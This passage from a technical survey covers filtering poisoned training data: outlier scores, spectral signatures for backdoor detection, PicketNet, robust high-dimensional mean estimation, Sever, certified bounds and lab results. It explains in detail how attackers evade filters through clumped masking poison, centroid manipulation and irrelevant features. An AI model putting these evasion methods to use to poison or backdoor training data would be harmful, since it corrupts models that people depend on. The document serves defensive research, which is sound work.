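A distance of two units may be normal in a sparse region and very unusual in a dense one. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), give the example of 400 records in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray record just outside the tight cluster. If the stray is closer to the tight cluster than the loose cluster's members are to each other, no single distance limit can flag it without also flagging the whole loose cluster. Their *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares each record's density with that of its own neighbours:

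- reach(*p*, *o*) = the larger of *d*(*p*, *o*) and the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th neighbour
- density(*p*) = 1 ÷ (average of reach(*p*, *o*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *p*)
- LOF(*p*) = (average density of those neighbours) ÷ density(*p*)

The first line replaces very small distances with a typical local distance, so that chance fluctuations don't dominate the density. Breunig and colleagues prove that records deep inside an even cluster have an LOF close to 1, whether the cluster is tight or loose. An LOF of 3 means that the density around a record's neighbours is, on average, three times the density around the record itself.

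### Masking in a set of eight records

Nearest-neighbour scores can miss certain outliers, as a small example shows. Suppose a telephone company has eight records labelled "left within a year", with the monthly bill as the only feature. An attacker supplied the last two. The centroid of all eight is $29.

| Monthly bill ($) | Record | Distance to centroid | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to second-nearest neighbour |
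|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | clean | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | clean | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | clean | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| 19 | clean | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 24 | clean | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 31 | clean | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 60 | poisoned | 31 | 1 | 29 |
| 61 | poisoned | 32 | 1 | 30 |

A filter that drops the two records with the highest scores removes both poisoned records if the score is distance to the centroid. If the score is distance to the nearest neighbour, the filter removes the clean customers at $24 and $31 and keeps the poisoned records, which have the lowest scores in the table because each makes the other look normal. This effect, in which abnormal records escape detection because there are several of them, is called *masking*. Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek (2009) state more generally in *Outlier Detection Techniques* that a large enough set of similar abnormal records looks like a cluster.

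Using the second-nearest neighbour exposes the pair. The same is true of LOF. With *k* = 1, both poisoned records score exactly 1, the value for an ordinary record, but with *k* = 2 they score 2.05, well above the highest clean score of 1.42. The attacker can defeat a larger *k* by adding more records to the cluster. Six near-identical records mask one another when *k* = 5, and they make up only 0.06% of a dataset of 10,000. Exact copies are even worse for LOF, because *k* copies of a record give it infinite density. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions, but that would not help here because the bills differ by a dollar, so the poisoned records are already at distinct positions.

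An attacker can also mask poison from the centroid score, but this takes much more of it. Suppose the attacker instead adds four records at $60. They pull the centroid up to $35.10, and the clean customer at $10 is now farther from it ($25.10) than the poison is ($24.90). The poison makes up 40% of the class, whereas two records were enough to mask it from the nearest-neighbour score. Koh and colleagues also distinguish detectors that a few points can sway from detectors that depend on broad averages, and they build attacks against both.

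### One-class support vector machines and isolation forests

A one-class support vector machine learns the outline of the data as a whole. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a simple region that holds most of the data, with the share ν outside it bounded in advance. The method maps each record *x* to a new set of features φ(*x*) and finds the plane *w*·φ(*x*) = ρ that separates most of the mapped records from the origin with the widest margin. The outlier score is

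*s* = ρ − *w*·φ(*x*),

which is positive outside the region. With the usual choice of φ, the term *w*·φ(*x*) equals a weighted sum over the training records,

Σ α*ᵢ* exp(−γ‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²),

in which each contribution is large if *x* is close to *xᵢ* and fades with distance at a rate that γ sets. The score is therefore low where training records are plentiful. A clump of poison raises the sum around itself, but no weight α*ᵢ* can exceed 1/(ν*n*), where *n* is the number of training records. With 10,000 records and ν at 5%, six near-identical records add at most 0.012 to the sum, too little to hide them unless γ is so large that every record's sum is tiny.

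Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, uses no distances at all. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and goes on cutting each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. A record far from the others ends up alone after few cuts. The forest repeats this over many random trees, each grown from a sample of *n* records, and computes

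*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*), with *c* = 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

Here *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record, and *c* is the number a typical record needs. With 256 records per tree, *c* is about 10.2. A record that needs four cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs twelve scores 0.44.

Clumps are also a problem for isolation forests, because one cut may separate a clump from the other records but leave its members together. Isolating a record then takes one more cut if the clump has two members, but about eight if it has a hundred. Growing each tree from a small sample helps, because a sample of 256 from 10,000 records contains on average fewer than three of a hundred poisoned ones. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that the method effectively detects geometrically isolated points within a finite sample,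 but the members of a tight clump are not isolated in that sense.

### Spectral signatures

Poison that looks ordinary in its raw features may stand out in the features that a neural network computes from them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find backdoor poison in sets of images. Their method first trains a network on the contaminated data. For each class, it then takes the vector *R*(*x*) of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image and subtracts the class average *R̄*. It finds the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most and scores each image by

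*s* = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

The defender drops the highest scores in every class and trains a new network from scratch.

The method should work because the trigger predicts the false label perfectly, so training amplifies whatever internal signal the trigger produces. All the poisoned images share that signal, and it becomes the main way images in the class differ. When Tran and colleagues added car images with the trigger to a set of cat images, the spread along the main direction (the top singular value) rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second-largest singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031. Neither the same calculation on raw pixels nor the length of the vectors *R*(*x*) separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

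A spectral score is computed similarly to a subspace score. However, it is high for records far out along the main direction of variation, on the theory that the poison created that direction, whereas a subspace score is high for records that lie off the main directions.

Whether it did depends on how much poison there is. Let the poison make up a share ε of a class, let Δ be the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned vector, and let σ² be the largest variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups if

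Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here, separation means that some threshold has less than a share ε of the clean records scoring above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned records scoring below it. At ε = 5% the averages have to be 11σ apart, and at 1% more than 24σ. The constant 6 is loose, but the required distance does grow as ε shrinks, because poison whose average is Δ away from the clean average adds only ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along its own direction. At low poisoning rates, some natural variation among clean images may be larger than that. This probably explains a result in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code. Scores that combined more directions worked better at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones, and no setting was best throughout.

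The method remains in use, with variations. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does not square the projection and flags images whose projection is far above the mean. That seems risky, since *v* and −*v* describe the same direction and the wrong choice of sign would give the poisoned images the lowest scores. A more basic limit is that the poisoned records must have something in common. In the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues judge spectral filters effective against many mislabelled images with a fixed patch, but find that many classical defences struggle when each image carries its own trigger.

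### PicketNet and the cut at both ends

Most of these scores require numeric records, but tables mix numbers with categories and short texts. PicketNet, the model inside the Picket system of Liu and colleagues, scores such records by how well it can predict each entry from the rest of the row. It is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It requires no clean examples, only that fewer than half of the records be corrupt.

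1. **Mask and predict.** The model hides one attribute of a record and predicts it from the others, then does the same for the next attribute. For a number, the loss is the squared error. For a category or a text, the model has to pick the true value out of a line-up with four random alternatives, and the loss is high if it gives the true value a low probability.
2. **Warm up.** It trains in this way on all the data for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
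3. **Record.** It trains for another 20 epochs and stores each record's average loss on each attribute. Full training takes 100 to 500 epochs, so this is still an early stage.
4. **Normalise and add.** It divides each loss by the median loss for that attribute and sums over the *T* attributes:

   Loss(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* Loss*ᵢ*(*x*) / median(Loss*ᵢ*).

5. **Cut.** It removes every record whose sum is below δ_low *or* above δ_high. The downstream model trains on the rest, and so does PicketNet itself from then on.

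Dividing each attribute's loss by its median loss puts squared errors and probabilities on one scale, and a few huge losses shift a median much less than a mean. Suppose a table has two attributes, the monthly bill with a median loss of 0.20 and the type of contract with a median loss of 0.50. A record with median losses on both scores 1 + 1 = 2. A record with a yearly total in the monthly column might have losses of 1.60 and 0.60 and score 8 + 1.2 = 9.2. A poisoned record from a tight cluster might have losses of 0.04 and 0.15 and score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

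A random or systematic error produces a high loss because it makes a row inconsistent with itself, so the model predicts the wrong entry badly. Liu and colleagues observe that effective poison tends to be concentrated in a few places, where the records support one another and appear normal. A network fits such a cluster quickly. Fifty near-identical records, for example, push its parameters in the same direction fifty times in every epoch, while an isolated outlier pushes them once. Early in training, the cluster's loss is therefore lower than that of clean records, which reveals poison that clustering hides from a nearest-neighbour score.

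The record with the highest outlier score therefore need not have the highest loss. If 100 of 1,000 records are clumped poison with low losses, a filter that drops the 100 highest-loss records removes only clean ones, and the poisoned share rises from 10% to 11%. To rank records by a single score, the defender needs one that is high for both very low and very high losses, such as the loss's distance from the median.

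Timing matters because by the end of training the network has had time to fit the corrupted records too, which shrinks the differences between them and the clean records. Liu and colleagues compared early and late filtering on three datasets, one with poison, one with systematic noise and one with random noise. Early filtering detected more corrupted records in all three.

The method needs attributes that predict each other. On synthetic tables, PicketNet performed better as the columns became more redundant, while the performance of the rival scores did not change. The method also uses only features, so flipping a record's label does not change its score. The low cut-off helps only against clustered poison. Liu and colleagues confirmed the unusually low losses using only one attack, the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, and only on numerical tables. Poison that an attacker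 deliberately spread out might well have ordinary losses.

### What each record is compared with

The same formula can give very different filters depending on the reference data, so the defender first has to decide whether to compare a record with its own class or with the whole dataset. Diallo, the loyal customer whom someone marked as having left, is unremarkable among all customers but would lie far from the average of those who really left. Scoring by class may therefore catch flipped labels. A related rule, *deep k-NN*, flags a record if its label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a network's internal features. *SAGE* (2026) points out that such rules rely on the labels of the entire training set, which an attacker may have corrupted.

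Scoring by class leaves less data for each comparison and can discard many clean images. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class because they do not know which one the attacker chose. Their photo collection has ten classes of 5,000 images. If 250 images are assumed to be poisoned, the filter removes 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The defender also has to decide whether to fit the score on the data as received or on trusted data. A common rule drops records more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example with eight bills, the poisoned bills inflate the standard deviation of the full set to $19.20. They then lie less than 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps them. The six clean records alone have a standard deviation of $7.20, which puts the poisoned bills nearly six standard deviations from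 the clean mean, so the rule would drop them. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker can also target the filter itself if it is fitted on contaminated data.

Paudice and colleagues fit one detector per class on a small part of the data that someone has checked by hand. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also builds its centroid and slab filters from a clean starting set that the attacker cannot tamper with. However, *SAGE* cites tests of five detectors that rely on a trusted set, in which performance collapsed once less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of the five did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned. A small trusted set may also lack rare but legitimate kinds of record, which the filter will treat as suspect.

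Filters fitted on contaminated data also remove clean records from rare groups more often. Liu and colleagues put random errors into 20% of a household survey and then filtered out 20% of the records. PicketNet's filter kept clean records of people who spoke a less common language 37 percentage points less often than clean records of people who spoke the majority language. The gap was 56 points for isolation forest but only 8 for a robust autoencoder, another model that scores records by reconstructing them.

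### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of the records. Koh and colleagues drop the top 5% of each class. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) flags the top 2% of spectral scores in a set of 50,285 social media examples used to prompt a language model, and reports the 873 flagged records as evidence that the method isolated the poison. This kind of rule would flag about as many records in clean data, so the count alone is not evidence of poison.

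Removing a fixed share of records is right only if that share matches the contamination rate. In their main comparison of filters, Liu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the records and had every filter remove 20%. This compares the scores fairly, but a real defender would not know the contamination rate.

A defender with trusted data can instead set the threshold at a percentile of the trusted records' scores. Paudice and colleagues use, for example, the 95th percentile, which about 5% of clean records should exceed. The number of records removed then depends on how many score above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 poisoned records join 10,000 clean ones, and all of them score higher than any clean record. A rule that drops the top-scoring 5% of the combined set removes 550 poisoned records and leaves the other 450. The threshold set from trusted data removes all 1,000, along with about 500 clean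 records. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar rule for PicketNet when a fairly clean validation set is available, with the two cut-offs placed so that the filter removes less than, for example, 5% of that set.

Without such a set, they plot a histogram of the losses and cut off the thin tails and any abnormal peak. Poisoned records that clump together form a separate peak at the low end. In their tests with poisoned data, this filtering brought downstream accuracy close to the clean baseline. The method requires a visible peak, which a few dozen poisoned records in a large table may not produce.

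Any filter can catch more poison by discarding more data, so *TraceGuard* (2026), on filtering poisoned training sets for models of images and text, reports both the share of poison caught and the share of clean records lost. Even these two figures may not be enough to choose the best threshold. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested how well several measures of a filter predicted how often the backdoor still worked after filtering and retraining. The share of clean records lost was almost unrelated to the backdoor's success rate. The best predictor in every group of tests was the proportion of the *remaining* records that were clean, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.87 in absolute value.

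## Mathematical results on what a filter can guarantee

### How far nearby records can move a centroid

No filter can remove poison that is identical to clean data, so a guarantee has to limit the damage from the poison that remains. For a centroid, this takes one line of algebra. Let *n* clean records have centroid μ, and let an attacker add *m* records *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ, all within distance *r* of μ. The centroid of the whole set is (*n*μ + Σ*pᵢ*)/(*n* + *m*), so it has moved by

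‖Σ(*pᵢ* − μ)‖ / (*n* + *m*) ≤ *mr*/(*n* + *m*).

The attacker reaches this limit by placing all *m* records at a single point at distance *r*.

In the two-class example, with 100 clean records around −1 and 100 around +1, ten records at −20 labelled positive raised the error from 15.9% to 25.4%. A filter that drops every record more than 3 units from the true mean of its labelled class would remove about 0.3% of the clean records. The attacker's best use of ten positive labels is then to put them all at the edge, at −2. The positive mean falls by 10 × 3/110 = 0.27, the boundary moves to −0.14, and the error is 16.1%. To raise the error back to 25%, the attacker would need about 175 records at −2, which is more than the 100 clean records in the class.

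A real defender doesn't know the true mean, μ. If the filter measures distance from the centroid of the contaminated data instead, *m* poisoned records at a single point pull that centroid towards them, which reduces their measured distance. With *n* clean records and a filter radius of *r*, the poison can then lie up to (1 + *m*/*n*)*r* from μ and still pass, and the largest shift in the mean rises from *mr*/(*n* + *m*) to *mr*/*n*. When *n* = 100 and *r* = 3, this raises the largest shift from 0.27 to 0.30 for ten poisoned records and from 1.5 to 3 for a hundred.

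A record that the filter removes can still do harm if the defender computes the centroid only once. A single record at −300 labeled positive pulls the class mean to about −2. The filter drops that record, but it also drops every positive record above 1, which is about half of the clean ones, and lets in poison as far out as −5. Using the median instead of the mean prevents this when the data has only one feature.

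### The argument that normal-looking poison does little harm

The intuition behind filtering, as Koh and colleagues describe it, is that poison resembling clean data will not change the model much, so an attacker has to use records that look different, and the defender can discard those.

1. Poison lowers accuracy only by changing what the learner computes from the data, such as the class means.
2. A small share of records can change this a lot only if they lie far from the clean records.
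3. Records far from the clean ones have higher outlier scores than the clean ones do.
4. A small change in what the learner computes costs little accuracy.

If all four premises hold, any poison that passes the filter is nearly harmless. Premise 1 holds for any learner that sees only the training set. Premise 2 is the inequality above when the learner computes means, but it fails for some other learners. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a linear classifier whose clean records occupy only some of the available dimensions. The attacker's trigger adds a fixed vector in an unused dimension. No clean record constrains the weight on that dimension, so a learner that looks for a rule with no training errors will also fit the poison. The number of poisoned records needed does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the contamination rate can be arbitrarily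 close to zero.

After a backdoor attack, the classifier stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned records. Under those assumptions, a defender can't avoid the filtering problem by changing the training method.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the dataset. In the worked example, a shift of 0.27 in one mean lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but the same shift would lower it much more if the class means were closer together. Premise 3 fails more often than the others, because of the number of features.

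### Why many features weaken a distance filter

As in the MNIST example, clean records with *d* independent features of standard deviation 1 lie about √*d* from their centroid, so a filter must allow distances of that size or discard much of the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that an attacker can therefore place a share ε of all records at distance √*d* in one common direction without any of them being unusually far away. This moves the mean by about ε√*d*.

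Suppose each record in the two-class example gains 783 features unrelated to its class, for 784 in all, and there are enough records to make sampling error negligible. A typical clean record now lies 28 units from its class mean. The attacker again adds records labeled positive, numbering 10% of the clean positives, and places them all at that distance. No limit on distance can remove them without also removing about half the clean records.

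| Features | Where the poison lies | Shift of the positive mean | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 784 | no poison | 0 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 3 units away, towards the negatives | 0.27 | 16.1% |
| 784 | 28 units away, towards the negatives | 2.55 | 69% |
| 784 | 28 units away, along an irrelevant feature | 2.55 | 35% |

In the third row, the positive mean moves past the negative mean and the classifier reverses most of its predictions. A slab filter using the true class means would catch this poison, because it is extreme along the line between those means. The filter would miss the poison in the last row, which has an ordinary value on the one useful feature but tilts the boundary towards a feature that carries no information.

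*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) describes the same weakness in other simple estimates of the mean. Taking the median of each feature separately leaves an error of about ε in each, for a total error of about ε√*d* over *d* features. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all records, can also have an error of order ε√*d*. The Tukey median, which combines the medians along every possible direction, has an error of only about ε, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

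### Removing records along the direction of excess variance

Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient method for estimating the mean whose error does not grow with the number of features, *d*. It works because a defender does not need to find every poisoned record. Poisoned records at distance √*d* in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean data, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. To move the mean, the poisoned records must lie in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

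The increase is easy to calculate. If a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ along some direction, those records lie on average at least δ/ε out in that direction. They therefore add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. In the example with 784 features, the poison makes up one eleventh of the positive class, and it raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to about 66. The defender can find the direction of largest variance with a standard calculation, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, without knowing where to look.

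Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe the filter as a loop:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining records, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project every record onto that direction and find a distance beyond which there are more records than clean data could plausibly supply.
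4. Discard the records beyond that distance and return to step 1.

The filter inevitably removes some clean records. The proof requires only that it remove more poison than clean data, which keeps the total loss of clean records proportional to ε. If the positive class has a variance of at most 2 in every direction when the loop stops, poison making up one eleventh of the class can shift its mean by at most 0.33, regardless of the number of features. In the worked example, this gives an error of about 16.2%, compared with the 69% that the distance filter allowed.

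The general guarantee depends on how often clean records take extreme values. If their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's and their variance is 1 in every direction, the error in the mean is of order ε√(log 1/ε). If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in any direction, the error is of order σ√ε. Both rates assume that the number of records is large compared with *d*.

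If the clean data have standard deviation at most σ and a fraction ε of the records is poisoned, no method can guarantee an error in the estimated mean below σ√ε, up to a constant factor, without stronger assumptions. For example, if 1% of the records lie ten standard deviations out on one side, they shift the mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation. These records could be poison or a rare, legitimate group in a distribution of bounded variance, and more data would not show which. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error of order ε is unavoidable even when the clean data are exactly normal, because an attacker can add poison that makes two normal distributions with slightly different means look identical.

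In a test on artificial data with 100 to 400 features and 10% of records corrupted, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the errors of the plain mean, a simple distance filter and the geometric median all grew with the number of features. Their own filter had almost the same error as the mean computed from only the clean records. The filter needed tuning because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The tuned version adjusts its cut-off until it discards roughly a share ε of the records, so the defender needs an estimate of the contamination rate.

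"Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical" tests a filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A known analysis of these data reproduces the map of Europe. The researchers added false records, which ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed the records of some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four records, and the researchers thought any robust method could reasonably treat them as outliers.

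### From means to classifiers

*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) had earlier applied the same idea to linear classifiers in Kearns and Li's model of malicious errors, again with error rate η. The simplest learner in this setting multiplies each record by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average as the direction *w* of the classifier. Coordinated poison can shift this average far. The paper's method therefore finds the direction in which the data vary most and, if the variance is suspiciously large, discards the records that extend far along it. It repeats these steps before taking the average.

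For records spread evenly over a ball in *d* dimensions, they prove that each round removes many poisoned records and few clean ones. The method reaches an error of *e* if η is at most of order

*e*²/log(*d*/*e*).

The noise rate that this method tolerates depends only logarithmically on the number of features, whereas the best earlier rate shrank with roughly the fourth root of that number. The method does less well as the target error *e* shrinks. Halving *e* cuts the noise it tolerates to about a quarter, while Kearns and Li's limit of *e*/(1 + *e*) falls only by roughly half.

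Later work weakens that dependence by assuming more about the data. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) tolerates a noise rate that need not shrink with the target error. Its algorithm discards records beyond a fixed distance, gives each remaining record a weight between 0 and 1, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss. This result is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which applies to the worst possible distribution. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the method to problems where only *s* features matter. The number of records required grows with *s*² but only with a power of the logarithm of *d*.

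These proofs are for linear classifiers and particular distributions of data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the spectral filter to almost any learner by using it on gradients instead of records. A learner settles where the gradients of the loss cancel, so poison can move the result only if its gradients are large and point in a common direction. *Sever* trains the model on all the data and computes each record's gradient *gᵢ* at the learned parameters. It then calculates the spectral-signature score with these gradients in place of a network's internal features:

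*s* = ((*gᵢ* − *ḡ*) · *v*)²,

where *ḡ* is the average gradient and *v* is the direction along which the gradients vary most. *Sever* removes the highest-scoring records, retrains, and repeats. A record that is extreme in some way that doesn't affect the model has an ordinary gradient and can stay.

The theorem assumes that the gradients of the clean records have variance at most σ² in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, *Sever* then returns parameters at which the gradient of the *true* loss, the average over clean data, is at most of order σ√ε, plus the base learner's error in minimising its loss. This bound also does not grow with the number of features, *d*, whereas simple outlier removal can only tolerate contamination of order 1/√*d*. For a convex loss, a small gradient means that the loss is near its minimum, provided that the parameters are limited in size. For a neural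 network, a small gradient is much weaker evidence of a low loss, since the gradient can also be zero at poor solutions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested *Sever* with a linear SVM on the Enron spam data, which have 4,137 training emails and more than 5,000 features. They generated the poison with the algorithm of Koh and colleagues under 96 settings. Without poison, the error was 3%. With poison equal to 1% of the clean data, *Sever*'s worst error was 7.34%. The rival methods, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient length, had worst errors between 13.43% and 20.48%.

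With 3% poison, the worst error for *Sever* rose to 13.53%. This happened because the first model classified some poisoned records correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero and an unremarkable score. After the filter removed other poisoned records, the retrained model misclassified the remaining ones and their scores rose sharply. Of 48 attacks, 42 never raised the error above 7%, and a third round of filtering reduced it to at most 7.4% for the other six.

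These are good results, but the experiments favoured the defender. The experimenters used the true contamination rate to decide how many records to remove, and they added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also chose the worst attacks on *Sever* from a fixed collection, so an attacker who optimised poison against *Sever* itself might do more damage.

A different experiment, on predicting drug activity, shows that the choice of score can matter more than the decision to filter. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the poison to fool the simpler filters. Most of those filters gave worse predictions than no filter because they removed mainly clean records, which increased the poison's share of the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that *Sever* has a weakness, since it assumes that clean gradients do not vary much more in one direction than in the others, but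 real data often have a few dominant directions.

### Certified bounds for a particular dataset

A guarantee "of order √ε" does not specify the constant, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether 3% poison will lower accuracy by two points or twenty. Steinhardt and colleagues calculate a numerical bound for a given dataset and filter that is meant to hold against every possible attack.

Let θ be any classifier, and let the attacker add ε*n* poisoned records to *n* clean ones, all from the set that the filter permits. Define

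*U*(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean records) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any permitted record).

The learner's average loss on the clean records cannot exceed *U*(θ), whatever the poison is. With the hinge loss, its error rate on those records cannot exceed *U*(θ) either. The same reasoning gives the bound that Suya and colleagues use to explain which datasets are vulnerable, where θ is the clean classifier.

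It works for every θ, however, so the defender is free to look for the one that gives the lowest bound. A classifier that sacrifices a little accuracy on clean data to avoid very large losses on permitted records may give a much tighter bound. Steinhardt and his co-authors search for it as follows:

1. Find the permitted record with the largest loss under the current θ.
2. Calculate *U*(θ) and remember the lowest value so far.
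3. Move θ a small step in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that record.
4. Repeat ε*n* times.

The records from step 1 form an attack. Training on them shows how much loss an attacker can actually cause on the mixture. For convex losses, the gap between this loss and the upper bound on the damage shrinks as the number of steps grows.

The certificate assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, which is reasonable with enough records and regularisation. It also assumes that the filter does not remove clean records that matter to the classifier. This second assumption needs checking in the setting that Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate, where the sphere and the slab both have their limits at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each discards 30% of the clean records. Because the calculation requires clean data, a designer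 can use it to learn how a filter would do on a known dataset, but not to certify a training set that may already contain poison.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" applies its method to linear SVMs trained on data that passed a combined sphere and slab filter. The filter used either the true class centroids, which no real defender has, or the centroids of the contaminated data.

| Dataset | Centroids in the filter | Poison as a share of clean records | Error without attack | Highest error under attack |
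|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | contaminated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | contaminated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

When the filter uses the true centroids, the certified limits at 30% poison are 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, so even an unknown attack should not do much more damage than those in the table. The classes in these two datasets are well separated relative to the region where the filter accepts points.

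The IMDB reviews have 89,527 features, one for each word, and most words are barely related to whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word enlarges the permitted region without moving the classes apart, as the irrelevant features did in the worked example. One-tenth of the poison used on MNIST nearly doubles the error on IMDB, even though the filter uses the true centroids. The certificate is also less precise for text, because the bound ignores the fact that word counts must be whole numbers. This leaves a wide gap between the bound and the best attack found.

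The last two rows show how much weaker the filter is when it has to estimate the centroids from contaminated data. The attacker puts nearly all the poison at one point, which moves one centroid and rotates the line between the two, along with the slab. The poison can then lie well beyond the other class's centroid, where the original slab would have excluded it. The sphere alone is too wide to prevent this. The effect is small at low poisoning rates, and the training loss on MNIST stays at or below 0.12 when the poison amounts to at most 5% of the clean records.

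Fitting the filter on contaminated data also weakens the guarantee. The permitted region now depends on the poison, so the attacker has to choose all the records together instead of finding the single worst one. The proof that the attack comes close to the bound no longer applies. For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues show that the problem reduces to four poisoned locations with unknown weights. They solve for the best locations exactly but sample the weights at random, so the resulting bound is an estimate. Koh and colleagues later built attacks that do comparable damage in practice against several filters fitted on contaminated data.

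### The limit at one half

All of these guarantees require the clean records to be in the majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a simple reason. Suppose half of the records are poison, and the attacker has made them an exact copy of the clean distribution, shifted by a large distance. The data then form two identical clouds. Any outlier score that treats the clouds alike gives both the same scores, and neither more computation nor more data of the same kind can show which cloud is clean.

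A filter that scores each class separately can reach this point well before half of the dataset is poisoned. If the two classes are the same size before poisoning and the attacker gives all the poison one label, the poison makes up half of that class when it is a third of all records. In the Enron data, where 30% of the clean emails are spam, poison labeled as spam would equal the clean spam in number when it is 23% of all records.

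Charikar and colleagues propose two ways around the limit. The first is for the learner to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If a share α of the records is clean, the list has to contain roughly 1/α answers, because the attacker can build that many equally plausible clusters of records. The second is for the defender to use a little trusted data to choose from the list. The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a handful may be enough to choose among ten candidates. Estimating a mean with thousands of features from scratch would take far more.

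The chosen answer can only be as good as the best one on the list. For a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the fraction of clean data. When a tenth of the data is clean, σ/√α is more than three standard deviations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the lists from earlier methods were all this rough, so a large error remained even after trusted data was used to pick the best candidate. The paper studies how to make the lists more accurate.

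## Laboratory tests of filters against attacks that ignore them

Mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that real datasets meet only roughly, so researchers also poison real datasets, filter them, and measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining records. In most of these tests, the attacker knows the classifier and its training data but chooses the poison as if nobody would filter it. The poisoned records must have values that the application accepts, but they can be far from the clean records. The results are therefore closer to a best case for the defender than to a typical one.

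### Optimised poison in emails and handwritten digits

Paudice and colleagues tested whether poisoned records look unusual when an algorithm has optimised them against the classifier. Their attack applies the gradient method to one record at a time, starting from clean records that cause a large loss once their labels are flipped. In an artificial problem with two features and 25 records per class, a single poisoned record shifted the classifier's boundary markedly. The record ended up at the edge of the permitted square, far from the clean records with the same label.

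Their main tests trained a linear classifier on Spambase, a set of emails described by which of 54 terms they contain, and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Each of ten random splits of Spambase supplied 200 emails to train the classifier, another 200 trusted emails to fit the filter, 400 to guide the attack, and the rest for testing. For MNIST the numbers were 800, 800 and 1,000. The contamination rate is measured against the number of clean training records, so 20% means 40 poisoned emails added to 200 clean ones.

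The table gives the test error in percent. Each filter drops records that score above the 99th percentile of the trusted records in their class.

| Outlier score | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 5% poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 11.2 | 19.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 39.1 |
| distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 11.4 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
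| distance to nearest of 20 random records | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| local outlier factor | 11.1 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| one-class SVM | 11.4 | 13.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

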